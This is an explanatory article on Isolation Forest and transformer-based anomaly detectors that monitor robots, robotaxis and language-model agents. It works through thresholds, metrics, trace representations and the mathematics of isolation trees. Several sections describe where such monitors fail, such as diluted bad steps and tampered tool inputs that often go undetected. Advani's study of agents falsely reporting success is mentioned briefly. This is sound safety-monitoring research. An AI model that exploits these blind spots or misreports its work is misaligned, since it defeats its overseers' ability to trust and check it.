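# Isolation Forest and transformer methods for detecting anomalous behaviour in autonomous systems, and their weaknesses

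## What anomaly detection means for an autonomous system

Anomaly detection means finding observations that differ from most of the data. Card issuers use it to catch fraud, network administrators to catch intruders, and factories to catch machines that are wearing out. Engineers also apply it to autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, robots, and software agents that carry out computer tasks with little human involvement. The detector runs alongside the system, monitors a record of its behaviour, and raises an alarm when something in the record is unusual, so that a person or a fail-safe routine can take over. Two common designs are Isolation Forest and the transformer. Isolation Forest, which Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou published in 2008, works by splitting data at random. The transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models.

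*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality", and expresses this in terms of probability. If p⁺(x) is the probability density of an observation x when the system behaves normally, the anomalies are the observations for which p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where τ is a small cut-off. Nobody knows p⁺ for a car or a robot, so a detector has to use recorded data to estimate either p⁺ or something else that ranks observations in the same order.

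That definition does not mention harm. Some other definitions do require something to have gone wrong. *RoboVAD* (2026), a video benchmark of robot-arm failures, defines an anomaly as any observable deviation from the intended interaction between the robot, the objects it handles and its surroundings. However, a detector without labels can use only frequencies, which do not show what was intended.

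### Three behaviour streams

An anomaly detector works on a behaviour stream, the time-ordered record of what an autonomous system senses, decides and does. For a car, the stream might hold speed, steering angle, braking and throttle, with a new row several times a second. For comparison, *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a rule from the US federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, phases in a requirement from September 2028 that crash recorders keep the last 20 seconds before a crash at ten samples a second. The original standard was five seconds at two samples a second, so the record grows from about 10 rows to about 200, but a detector that monitors a whole trip needs far more.

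Robot arms produce denser streams. *The voraus-AD Dataset for Anomaly Detection in Robot Applications* (Brockmann, Rudolph and colleagues, 2023) presents recordings of a six-axis arm picking up cans and setting them down, with 130 signals logged 500 times a second, including the position, velocity and torque of every joint. *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (Grambow, Fenner and colleagues, 2025) uses the same sampling rate for an arm plugging in a cable. Each run, or complete attempt at the task, took 43 seconds on average and produced more than 21,000 rows.

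A software agent's stream consists mostly of text. In the agents discussed here, a language model picks each action. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes such an agent as a rule that maps the history of interactions to the next action, which is either a tool call (a request to an outside program, such as a search engine or a database, with parameters filled in) or a signal that the task is finished. An agent that books a meeting might search a calendar, read two entries, create an event, send an invitation and stop. In *MAADBench*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) had teams of language-model agents solve escape-room puzzles. For each action, they logged which agent acted, the type of action, the messages in and out, and measurements such as the time taken and the amount of text processed.

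### Odd points, odd contexts and odd sequences

A single reading is sometimes enough to identify an anomaly. *FactoryNet* (2026), a dataset of industrial robot faults, includes runs in which a joint moves outside its configured position limits and triggers a safety stop. This is a point anomaly, a value that is abnormal regardless of what came before it or what else was happening. Fixed limits on raw signals can catch many such cases, and early driving monitors used them. *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios* (2025) describes earlier detectors that set thresholds on speed and brake pedal signals, or used acceleration and steering to detect aggressive driving, but describes such rules as effective only in simple cases.

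A contextual anomaly is a value that would be ordinary at another time or place. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) documents one in Waymo's robotaxis. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. After a software update, the driving system had begun to treat the car as an obstruction to the bus, so it moved the car out of the way. Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles; it knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Pulling away from 5 mph is usually normal, but all 50 states, CBS News reported, require vehicles to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and its stop arm out. In the notation of Ruff and colleagues, the relevant quantity is p⁺(x | t), the density of the observation x given its context t. A detector that receives the car's speed but not the state of the stop arm cannot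 compute this density.

In the remaining type, usually called a collective anomaly, each point is ordinary but the sequence is odd. Lake (2025), in *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control*, reported on a robotaxi that repeatedly circled a parking lot with its passenger on the way to Phoenix airport. Any one of those turns would look normal, so a detector can find the repetition only by scoring many moments together, for instance as a window, a fixed-length slice of the stream. Software agents also produce collective anomalies. *TrajAD* (2026), a study of faulty agent runs, lists infinite loops among the common anomalies, along with redundant actions that are plausible individually but wasteful together.

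### From a score to an alarm

Most detectors give each observation an anomaly score, a number that rises as the observation becomes more unusual. A natural choice is s(x) = −log p(x), where p(x) is the detector's estimate of the probability of x. With natural logarithms, an event with probability 1 in 10 scores 2.3, and an event with probability 1 in 10,000 scores 9.2. The detector raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold. Some papers flip the sign, so that low scores indicate anomalies and the detector raises an alarm when the score is below the threshold.

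Grambow and colleagues set their anomaly thresholds using data from normal runs. They first trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, on windows of 100 samples (a fifth of a second) from these runs. The difference between a window and its rebuilt copy is the reconstruction error, which tends to be larger for movements unlike those in training. They then fed the network normal runs it had not trained on, averaged the absolute error over each window separately for every signal, and used each signal's largest average as its threshold.

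The threshold is set so that none of those normal runs sets off an alarm. The next normal run still might, because the largest error in a small sample is a poor guide to the largest error that normal work will ever produce. Adding a tolerance factor to the threshold reduces such false alarms, but Grambow and colleagues note that it also makes the detector less sensitive to real failures. Every threshold involves this trade-off. Ruff and colleagues recommend flagging more where a missed anomaly would have serious consequences, but warn that false alarms become a burden in monitoring tasks that generate a great deal of data. For example, if a window starts at every sample, a 43-second run of a robot arm at 500 samples a second contains over 21,000 windows, and a detector that wrongly flags one normal window in ten thousand will produce about two false alarms per run.

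### Levels of supervision

Detectors also differ in what their builders know about the training data. An unsupervised detector learns from unlabelled data that may contain anomalies. Ruff and colleagues describe such data as a mixture, (1 − η)P⁺ + ηP⁻, where P⁺ is the distribution of normal behaviour, P⁻ is the distribution of anomalies, and η is the contamination, or the share of anomalies in the training set. The larger η is, the more the detector learns to treat anomalies as normal. A one-class detector learns only from data that its builders believe to be normal. A semi-supervised detector also gets a small number of labelled anomalies (5% in the tests by Ma and colleagues). A supervised detector has a label for every training example, which makes the task close to ordinary classification. The task still differs because "anomalous" covers everything that is not normal, and past anomalies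 seldom represent future ones.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. Brockmann et al. and Grambow et al. both use "semi-supervised" for training on normal data alone, which this section calls one-class training, and Brockmann et al. add that other papers call it "unsupervised". Ruff et al. find this use of "semi-supervised" confusing. They also doubt that the one-class setting is common in practice, since few people can confirm that every hour of a recording is normal. Training described as one-class is often unsupervised training with an optimistic assumption about η.

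Labels for unsafe behaviour would remove much of the guesswork, but they are scarce. Brockmann and colleagues point out that a robot starting a new job has no record of failures, and that later failures may come from wear, changes in the surroundings or unforeseen chain reactions. Staging failures helps a little. Their team induced 755 anomalous runs of 12 types, including collisions and gripping errors. Researchers can stage such failures in a laboratory with a can and a conveyor belt, but they cannot stage a robotaxi's collision with a school bus on a public road.

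Runs of software agents are easy to collect but expensive to label. Ma and colleagues compared the effort behind several collections of agent runs. In one, a first annotator spent 35 minutes on each run and four others then checked it for 20 minutes each, a total of 115 minutes, or about $38 at $20 an hour. In another, three experts needed 84.3 person-hours for 184 runs. Labels can also become outdated, because a new language model inside the same agent makes different mistakes. *TrajAD* reports that existing datasets mostly contain reference solutions and no faulty runs, so it creates faulty runs by altering good ones. An anomaly label also doesn't necessarily mean "unsafe". MAADBench defines an anomaly as a failed action, such as a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, and nearly a fifth of the actions in its evaluation set meet this definition.

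### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a fleet operator reviews 1,000 runs by hand and finds 20 unsafe. A detector had raised an alarm on 50 of those runs. These invented figures are enough to define the standard measures.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Safe runs | 34 | 946 | 980 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 16 of 50, or 0.32. Recall is the share of unsafe runs that the detector caught, 16 of 20, or 0.80. The false-positive rate is the share of safe runs that set off an alarm, 34 of 980, or about 0.035. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), which is 0.46 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging every run.

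All four depend on the threshold. If the operator lowered it until the detector caught 19 of the 20 unsafe runs, and the number of alarms rose to 200, recall would rise to 0.95 and precision would fall below 0.10. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of runs that are truly unsafe, so rare dangers are especially hard to measure.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates a detector without fixing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate across all possible thresholds, and the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe run scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. A detector that scores at random gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

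The AUROC cannot be calculated from the table alone. The 20 unsafe and 980 safe runs form 20 × 980 = 19,600 pairs of one unsafe and one safe run. In 16 × 946 = 15,136 of these pairs, the unsafe run must have the higher score, because it lies above the threshold and the safe run does not. In 4 × 34 = 136 pairs, the safe run must have the higher score. The order of the remaining pairs is unknown, so the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.77 to 0.99. An operator also cannot work out from the AUROC alone how many alarms to expect.

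### Routine, novel and unsafe

The table groups all safe runs in one row, whether or not the situation was new. Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, sort traffic scenarios by whether the training data contained anything similar and whether the scenario could lead to a collision. Joining a freeway for the first time is new and harmless, while a person stepping out from behind a parked construction trailer is new and dangerous. Overtaking a cyclist is familiar but still carries a risk.

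Their scenarios concern the traffic around a car, but the same questions can be used to classify an autonomous system's own behaviour. Routine safe behaviour is harmless and common in the training data, such as a robotaxi's daily stop at the same kerb. Novel safe behaviour is also harmless, but rare or absent in the training data. Unsafe behaviour causes or risks harm, and may be rare or common.

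An anomaly score measures only how unfamiliar an observation is. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) define a corner case as an observation whose probability under the training data is close to zero. They conclude that a kind of weather stops being a corner case once the training set includes it. Fog would then no longer count as a corner case, but it would be just as dangerous to drive in. Whether an observation is unusual also depends on which data it is compared with. They object to an earlier classification of traffic jams as anomalies because the BMW and Daimler systems that take over the driving under limited conditions operate only in traffic jams.

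Some authors distinguish an anomaly, which comes from a different process, from an outlier, a rare product of the normal process, and a novelty, a sign that normality itself has shifted. In an example from Ruff and colleagues, a dog among cats is an anomaly, a LaPerm (a rare cat breed) is an outlier, and a new cat breed is a novelty. They add that the methods for finding all three are essentially the same, so the distinction gives the detector no more information to use. A dangerous fault may also barely show in the data. One of the faults that Brockmann and colleagues staged was a collision between the robot arm and a loosely hanging cable, which barely changed the signals even though a tangled cable can be a major safety hazard.

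## How a record of behaviour becomes input for a detector

Most anomaly detectors take numbers in a fixed layout, but the log of a software agent's run is mostly text and can be any length. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example in which a coding agent opens the file misc.py, fixes a bug by replacing a wrong comparison operator, and runs the tests. For each step, the log holds the agent's written reasoning, its action and the response, such as the file's contents or the test output.

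Turning logs into lists of steps takes some work, because agent frameworks write their logs differently. Ayyad and colleagues collected runs from five frameworks, including OpenHands, which writes a flat list of actions, and Moatless, which nests the actions in a search tree. Their parser converts every run to one format that gives each step's command, files touched, tests run, edit size and response. Developers can avoid some of this work by logging in a standard format from the start. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) explains the conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software. Each agent invocation, model call and tool call becomes a "span", or timed step, while durations and token counts (tokens are the word fragments a language model processes) become metrics.

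Logs also contain a lot of text unrelated to behaviour. In the data of Ayyad and colleagues, the string "execute_bash:" appeared 79,431 times, while random seeds were new almost every time. A detector could flag each new seed as unfamiliar behaviour, so they replaced such strings with placeholders and deleted the boilerplate. Because they wanted to compare how agents work rather than whether the agents succeed, they also deleted "passed" and "exit code 0", which a safety monitor would probably keep.

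### A table of summary features

The simplest input is one row of numbers per run. The bug fix might become 3 steps, 0 repeated calls, 4,100 tokens and 38 seconds (the last two figures are invented). In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025), Pathak, Kumar and colleagues built such rows for two teams of agents, one answering questions about the stock market and one doing research and writing. They turned OpenTelemetry spans into 16 features describing tokens, delays, the path taken, the prompts and the model. The counts of tools, steps, distinct steps and agents influenced their detectors most.

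That ranking partly reflects the labelling rule, under which a run was anomalous if any agent or tool ran more than once. A feature that counts calls therefore comes close to restating the label. The two best detectors missed some anomalies, including short runs in which an agent took a wrong path without looping or causing an error.

A feature that predicts failure in one kind of task may also be uninformative in another. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied 660 runs of customer-service agents. In the airline tasks, failing agents worked longer before giving up, and transcript length predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.740. In the retail tasks, failing runs were slightly shorter than successful ones, and the AUROC was 0.456, a little worse than chance.

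A feature table discards the sequence of the steps. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) includes a retail task in which an agent has to change both the delivery address and the items in an order. If the agent edits the items first, the edit runs without an error but changes the order's status, and the address can no longer be updated. A count of the calls is the same whichever edit the agent attempts first.

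Converting a record into input for a detector also removes most of its content. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) looked for attacks that tamper with what an agent sends to its tools or receives from them, while leaving the pattern of calls mostly unchanged. A neural network reached an AUROC of 0.64 when given only the tool names, the lengths of the responses and a crude numerical fingerprint of the inputs, and 0.917 with embeddings of the text.

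Some faults can be detected from message counts. In *ContraLog*, Dietz, Klede and colleagues (2026) gave an Isolation Forest the number of messages of each type in logs from the Thunderbird supercomputer. It reached an F1 of 0.83 after tuning on labelled examples, but scored zero without tuning. Their own transformer, which processes the text of the messages in order, reached 0.97. When they altered normal logs from a file system, deleting a message raised the transformer's anomaly score more than moving one did.

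### An average of step embeddings

An embedding represents a piece of text as a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. Ayyad and colleagues represent each step (an action and its response) as 768 numbers. The three-step bug fix becomes a 3 × 768 table, and a 40-step run becomes a 40 × 768 table. Isolation Forest needs the same number of columns for every run, so a common solution is to average the embeddings of the steps. If eᵢ is the embedding of step i, a run of n steps becomes v = (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n.

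The average of a run's steps gives a rough idea of what the run was about, but it is the same regardless of the order of the steps. It can also hide a single bad step among many good ones. If one step in a run of n lies a distance d from the typical step in some direction, it moves the average by only d/n. If ordinary steps vary independently in that direction with standard deviation σ, the average of a normal run has standard deviation σ/√n, so the bad step shifts the average by d/(σ√n) standard deviations. With d = 6σ, the shift is three standard deviations in a run of 4 steps, which is easy to notice, but only one in a run of 36 steps, which is well within normal variation. A bad step is probably even harder to detect in real runs, because their tasks also differ, and adding steps doesn't average those differences away.

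An alternative is to score each step separately and use the highest score. Naagarajan and Streif did this with a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. On one set of 150 customer-service runs, the highest step score gave an AUROC of 0.810, while the average gave 0.651. Averaging hurts detection most when the problem is confined to one step. On most of their arithmetic problems, the average did better because a wrong answer tended to disturb several steps slightly. For one model, the average gave 0.840 and the highest score gave 0.809.

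*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) found that averaging over all the tokens in a step works better than using only the last token, because errors often appear in the middle of a step.

Some methods keep more than the average. Ayyad and colleagues added the standard deviation of the step embeddings and the embeddings of the first, middle and last steps, giving 3,840 numbers per run. Zavrak combined the average with the largest value in each column, and a classifier trained on labelled attacks reached an AUROC of 0.975. Pooled embeddings can therefore retain a strong signal, at least when a classifier can learn from labels which columns matter, but an unsupervised detector has no labels to learn from.

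The signal can be weak even before pooling. Zavrak's neural network caught 37% of attacks that changed only the input to a tool, such as a file path or a document number, compared with 87% of attacks that changed both the input and the response. The reason may be that replacing one value in a line of text barely changes its embedding.

### An ordered sequence of events

A sequence keeps the steps in order, so a bug fix recorded as open, edit, test is a different input from open, test, edit. Each event can be a symbol or an embedding. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, used symbols to represent the actions of agents that manage email, shopping and payments. A run might include GET_amazon_cart, which reads a shopping cart, and end with POST_supervisor_message, which reports that the task is finished. Many agents that falsely reported success had read data without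 changing any of it, which is visible from the symbols alone. A simple classifier trained on single symbols and neighbouring pairs from labelled runs detected false success with an AUROC of 0.95 on tasks that were not in its training data.

Symbols omit details, such as which item was in the cart and what the shop replied. Dietz and colleagues describe the same problem in computer logs, where standard tools reduce each message to a template, so readings of 9 V and 12 V can become the same event. A sequence of embeddings retains more detail, but it needs a model that accepts inputs of varying length, such as a transformer or a recurrent network. A recurrent network processes one step at a time and updates a running summary.

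### Trajectory Guard

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) tried three ways of representing an agent's run. The data came from two public collections, one with steps written as short English commands and the other with structured tool calls. Advani trained on 5,752 good runs and set aside 1,000 others for testing. To make anomalies, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into good runs, which gave 836 anomalous test runs. In one example, a phone company's agent checks roaming charges, adds international calling, upgrades an iPhone and transfers a landline. In the anomalous version, it also searches for new apps and checks for maintenance on phone towers.

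Advani first averaged the step embeddings and gave the result to three standard detectors: an Isolation Forest, a one-class SVM (which draws a boundary around the training data) and a variational autoencoder (a probabilistic version of the autoencoder). The last row of the table is calculated from the number of test runs and is not a result from the paper.

| Method | Input | Precision | Recall | F1 |
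|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | Averaged steps | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| One-class SVM | Averaged steps | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Variational autoencoder | Averaged steps | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Trajectory Guard | Ordered steps and task | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Flagging every run | None | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

A detector that flagged every run would have a precision of 0.46 (836/1,836), a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.63. The Isolation Forest had a lower F1. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 78% of the 1,000 good runs, compared with 70% of the anomalous ones.

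Advani blames averaging for diluting the bad steps, which is plausible but can't be the whole explanation. Two of the six steps in the phone company example are wrong, so they are not diluted much, and dilution alone would not make a detector worse than guessing. The inserted steps may also have hidden the anomalies by making the runs longer, as they did in both examples that Advani prints. An average over more steps tends to lie closer to the centre of the data, where a detector flags little. The thresholds may matter too. Advani chose Trajectory Guard's threshold to maximise F1 on a validation set that included anomalies. A similar search for the Isolation Forest should have found a threshold at least about as good as flagging everything, so the standard detectors probably did not get the same tuning.

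Advani next treated an anomaly as a mismatch between a run and its task, and fine-tuned an embedding model to place each task close to its own run. This raised F1 to about 0.82, but the method still ignored the order of the steps and didn't transfer well between the two formats.

Trajectory Guard itself combines the task with the sequence. One part of the network turns the task description into 128 numbers. Another part, a recurrent network, processes the steps in order, compresses them into 128 numbers and then tries to rebuild the original sequence. Training minimises

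L = max(0, d(task, own run) − d(task, other run) + 1) + 0.5 × reconstruction error,

where d is the distance between two lists of 128 numbers. The first term keeps a task closer to its own run than to runs for other tasks, and the second teaches the network what a normal sequence looks like. On the validation set, training with the reconstruction term alone gave an F1 of 0.75, the task-matching term alone gave 0.82, and both together gave 0.92. So knowing the order of the steps was not enough, and much of the improvement came from knowing what the agent was supposed to do.

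GPT-5 wrote the anomalies, and Advani acknowledges a risk of circularity, since a detector may learn to spot the kind of mistake that one language model invents. Advani also doesn't compare the high score with that of a simple count of steps, which might do well if the inserted steps usually made runs longer. On two outside collections of attacks and failures, Trajectory Guard had a recall of 0.86 and 0.92, but these contained no normal runs on which to measure false alarms. Its F1 also fell with run length, from 0.96 on runs of 2 to 5 steps to 0.87 on runs of 11 or more, which Advani attributes to compressing every run into 128 numbers, however long it is.

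### Windows, stride and scaling for sensor data

A robot's stream already consists of numbers, but it has no natural steps. Engineers usually cut it into windows of W samples, each starting S samples (the stride) after the previous one. A recording of N samples then gives ⌊(N − W)/S⌋ + 1 full windows. Grambow and colleagues use a stride of one, which gives the largest possible overlap, and cut each run separately so that no window mixes two runs. *TPA-AD* (2026), a method for finding faults in bearings, uses windows of 512 samples with a stride of 256. Those settings would give only 82 windows for a 43-second robot run with 21,500 samples.

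The windows would also leave 252 samples over at the end, about half a second. *TPA-AD* discards them, which could remove the moment when a robot drops something. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) instead fills the last window by repeating the final value, which adds a flat stretch that never happened. *TranAD* (2022), a transformer detector, has to pad the windows at the start of a recording instead, because each window ends at the current sample.

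Windowing also changes what counts as an anomaly. *TPA-AD* labels a whole window anomalous if any sample in it is, so a fault lasting one sample can produce two anomalous windows when windows overlap by half. Dietz and colleagues apply the same rule to 60-second windows of supercomputer logs. Longer windows therefore tend to raise the share of windows labelled anomalous, even when the machine's behaviour is the same.

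There is no reliable rule for choosing the window length. *Unveiling the Flaws* (2024) explains that short windows miss slow patterns, while long ones can smooth over brief faults. The shortest windows sometimes do best. *Unveiling the Flaws* tried lengths from 1 to 1,000 on a detector that predicts the next reading, and got its best F1 with a window of 1. *ASTER* (2026) tested lengths from 4 to 64 and also did best with the shortest. On one of its datasets, AUROC fell from 0.70 at length 4 to 0.64 at 16, then rose to 0.68 at 64.

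A detector can take each window as raw values, summary features or an embedding. *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption* (2026) passes sensor windows through pre-trained language models and gives the resulting numbers to an Isolation Forest.

Signals also have different units, and in methods based on distances or squared errors, a signal with large values can outweigh the others. *TranAD* rescales each signal using its minimum and maximum in the training data, roughly x′ = (x − min)/(max − min). If a car's speed ranged from 0 to 40 mph in training, 60 mph becomes 1.5 and still stands out. If the range were recalculated to include the new data, the same speed would become 1, the top of the normal scale. *TPA-AD* avoids this by calculating its scaling values only from normal training data and keeping them fixed.

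Rescaling each window by its own values discards even more information. A robot joint under twice its usual torque could look the same as a healthy one if the signal kept its shape. *Unsupervised Feature Construction for Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (2025) compared three ways of rescaling individual windows with no rescaling, using Isolation Forest and a method based on local density. No rescaling had the best average rank in most of the experiments. Grambow and colleagues also found no benefit from standardising their robot signals by mean and variance, and used the raw values.

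## How Isolation Forest scores behaviour

Isolation Forest ranks the rows of a table by how easily random cuts separate each row from the others. A row can describe a single event, a window of sensor data or a whole run. Liu, Ting and Zhou reasoned that anomalies are few and different, so a handful of random cuts will usually isolate an anomaly, while a normal row needs many more. Their method does not first build a model of normal data and then measure how far each observation departs from it, as many other detectors do.

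### Building the trees

The algorithm builds each isolation tree as follows:

1. Draw a subsample of ψ rows at random from the training data, without replacement.
2. Pick one column at random from those in which the rows still differ.
3. Pick a split value at random between that column's minimum and maximum, with every value equally likely.
4. Put the rows at or below the split value in one group and the remaining rows in another.
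5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 within each group until it contains only one row or identical rows, or until the tree reaches a depth limit.

It then builds more trees in the same way, each from a new subsample. *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms* (Cao, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey that Ting co-wrote, gives the original recommendation as 100 trees and subsamples of 256 rows. The most common implementation, *IsolationForest* in the free Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, has the same defaults and limits the depth to log₂ ψ, rounded up, which is 8 for 256 rows.

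Suppose a table of agent runs has four columns: steps, repeated calls, tokens and seconds. One run opened a very large file and used 61,000 tokens, while the others used between 1,000 and 11,000. Its other values are ordinary. The first split uses the token column with probability 1/4. If it does, the split value falls in the gap between 11,000 and 61,000 with probability 50,000/60,000, or 5/6. The first split therefore isolates this run about 21% of the time. It cannot isolate a run with middling values in all four columns, because a single split can separate only the highest or lowest value from the others.

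Isolation Forest's trees need no labels. A random forest, the better-known method for classification, also consists of many trees, but it chooses the splits that best separate labelled classes. Changing a column's units doesn't affect Isolation Forest's split probabilities. Recording the seconds column in milliseconds, for example, would stretch the whole range by the same factor. Taking logarithms would change the probabilities, because it shrinks the distances between large values more than those between small ones.

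### From path length to anomaly score

To score a row x, the detector sends it down every tree and counts the splits it passes before reaching a leaf. This count is the path length h(x). The anomaly score is

s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)]/c(n)), where c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n.

Here E[h(x)] is the average path length over all the trees, and n is the number of rows used to build each tree, so n = ψ when the algorithm draws subsamples. H(i) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i, which is roughly ln(i) + 0.577. Dividing by c(n), a typical path length for a tree of n rows, makes scores from trees of different sizes comparable.

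The formula for c(n) comes from binary search trees, which store values in sorted order. It gives the average number of comparisons needed to find that a value is not in the tree. An isolation tree has the same structure, and if its training values were evenly spaced along a line, its average path length would be exactly c(n).

For the usual subsample of 256 rows, c(n) is about 10.25. A row with an average path length of 10.25 scores 0.5, and one with an average of 4 scores 0.76. Scores approach 1 as paths get shorter and 0 as they get longer.

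The depth limit saves computation on normal rows, whose exact path lengths matter little. If several training rows still share a leaf when a tree reaches the limit, scikit-learn adds c(n), the typical path length for a group of n rows. For example, a leaf at depth 8 that holds five training rows has a path length of 8 + c(5), or about 10.57 splits.

### A worked example with five gaps

Because the splits are random, the usual way to find an average path length is to build many trees. In one dimension there is an exact answer. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derived the average that the forest approaches as the number of trees grows. Their result applies to a table with one column of distinct values, when every tree uses all the rows and has no depth limit. With the values sorted so that x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ, the expected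 depth of xᵢ is

h̄(xᵢ) = Σ (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xᵢ − xⱼ₋₁) for j = 2 to i, plus Σ (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xⱼ − xᵢ) for j = i + 1 to n.

The first sum covers the spacings between neighbouring values below xᵢ, and the second covers those above it.

Suppose an agent's log shows gaps of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 seconds between tool calls. How quickly a tree isolates the 10-second gap depends only on how it splits the group containing that gap. This group initially runs from 1 to 10, a width of 9. The first split falls between 4 and 10 with probability 6/9 and isolates the 10 immediately. Otherwise, it falls in one of the three lower intervals, each with probability 1/9, and removes the values below it. If it removes only the 1, the remaining group runs from 2 to 10, and the next split isolates the 10 with probability 6/8.

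Zheng and colleagues describe this process as a random walk. Its state is the pair of values at the two ends of the group. Each split moves one end inwards, and the probability of each move is the length of the spacing that the split hits, divided by the current width of the group. The walk stops when both ends meet at the value of interest. Earlier splits affect the next move only by setting the current ends, which makes it possible to calculate the expected number of steps.

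Each term in the formula is the probability that a split between two neighbouring values adds to the path. For the 10-second gap, a split between 1 and 2 adds to the path only if it comes before any split between 2 and 10, because a split between 2 and 10 would separate the 10 from both smaller values. Every position between 1 and 10 is equally likely, so this probability is 1/9. The probabilities for the other spacings are 1/8, 1/7 and 6/6, and the expected number of splits is the sum, 1/9 + 1/8 + 1/7 + 1 = 1.38. For the 3-second gap the sum is 1/2 + 1 + 1 + 6/7 = 3.36, and for the 1-second gap it is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 6/9 = 2.50.

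With H(4) = 2.083, c(5) is 4.167 − 1.6 = 2.57, which gives these scores:

| Gap between tool calls | Expected depth | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.50 | 0.51 |
| 2 seconds | 3.25 | 0.42 |
| 3 seconds | 3.36 | 0.40 |
| 4 seconds | 2.83 | 0.47 |
| 10 seconds | 1.38 | 0.69 |

The 10-second gap correctly gets the highest score. The 1-second gap gets the next highest, although it differs from its neighbour by only one second, because it lies at the end of the range, where a single cut can isolate it.

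In *RIFT*, Szalai and Horváth (2026) interpret each term as the apparent size of a spacing, which is its length divided by the distance from the point to its far end. Distant spacings look small, just as distant buildings do. A point inside a dense cluster is close to many spacings that look large, and their apparent sizes add up to a long path. From the 10-second gap, the three lower spacings look small and only the empty stretch beside it looks large.

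Zheng and colleagues also derived the expected depth of values absent from the training data. Between two training values, expected depth changes linearly. A new gap of 7 seconds is halfway between 4 and 10, so its expected depth is 2.11 and its score is 0.57. A value outside the training range gets the same depth as the nearest training value, so a stall of a minute or an hour would score 0.69, the same as the 10-second gap.

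Individual trees vary a lot. About two in three isolate the 10-second gap with one split, but one in 504 takes four. The standard deviation is 0.57 splits, and averaging over 100 trees reduces it to about 0.06. Zheng and colleagues also proved a general bound on how far the average can be from its expected value, but it is very loose. With 100 trees of 256 rows each, it rules out only errors larger than about 15 splits. In their experiments, however, the error fell rapidly when they increased the number of trees from 100 to 1,000.

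The exact formula doesn't extend to several columns, and averaging the expected depths calculated for each column separately can give the wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues tested this average on four points in two dimensions, (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 5). The true expected depth of the first point is 491/288, but the average is 492/288. They suggest that no general formula may exist. For a table with many features, the practical option is still to build the trees.

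### Why small subsamples help

Isolation Forest often does better when each tree contains only a small part of the data, although many statistical methods give better estimates with more data. Small samples help because anomalies can make one another harder to isolate, an effect statisticians call masking. Suppose the agent makes three long pauses, so that its gaps are 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, 10.1 and 10.2 seconds. To isolate the 10.1, a tree now has to separate it from the 10 and the 10.2 as well as from the shorter gaps. Its expected depth is 3.36, and with c(7) = 3.19 its score is only 0.48.

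Subsampling usually breaks up such clusters. If 200 of 100,000 runs got stuck in the same loop, a random subsample of 256 runs would contain 0.5 of them on average, and about 91% of the trees would contain at most one. A stuck run then has few near-copies in the tree to lengthen its path. This works only while the anomalies are rare. If 5% of the runs were stuck, each tree would contain about 13 of them, and they would mask one another again.

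Szalai and Horváth give another reason for subsampling, which also applies to their own detector. In a large dataset, the many redundant rows in dense normal regions can make distant anomalies look less isolated. Drawing fewer rows reduces this problem, one form of which statisticians call swamping.

The best subsample size depends on the data. Cao and colleagues recommend trying powers of two from 2 to 1,024, with the number of trees fixed at 100 or 200. They argue that it is unfair to compare an Isolation Forest on its default settings with carefully tuned methods. This is a reasonable complaint about benchmarks, but an operator without labelled anomalies cannot directly tell which size works best. For a related family of isolation methods, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the size that gives the most stable distribution of scores, assuming that most rows should score about the same.

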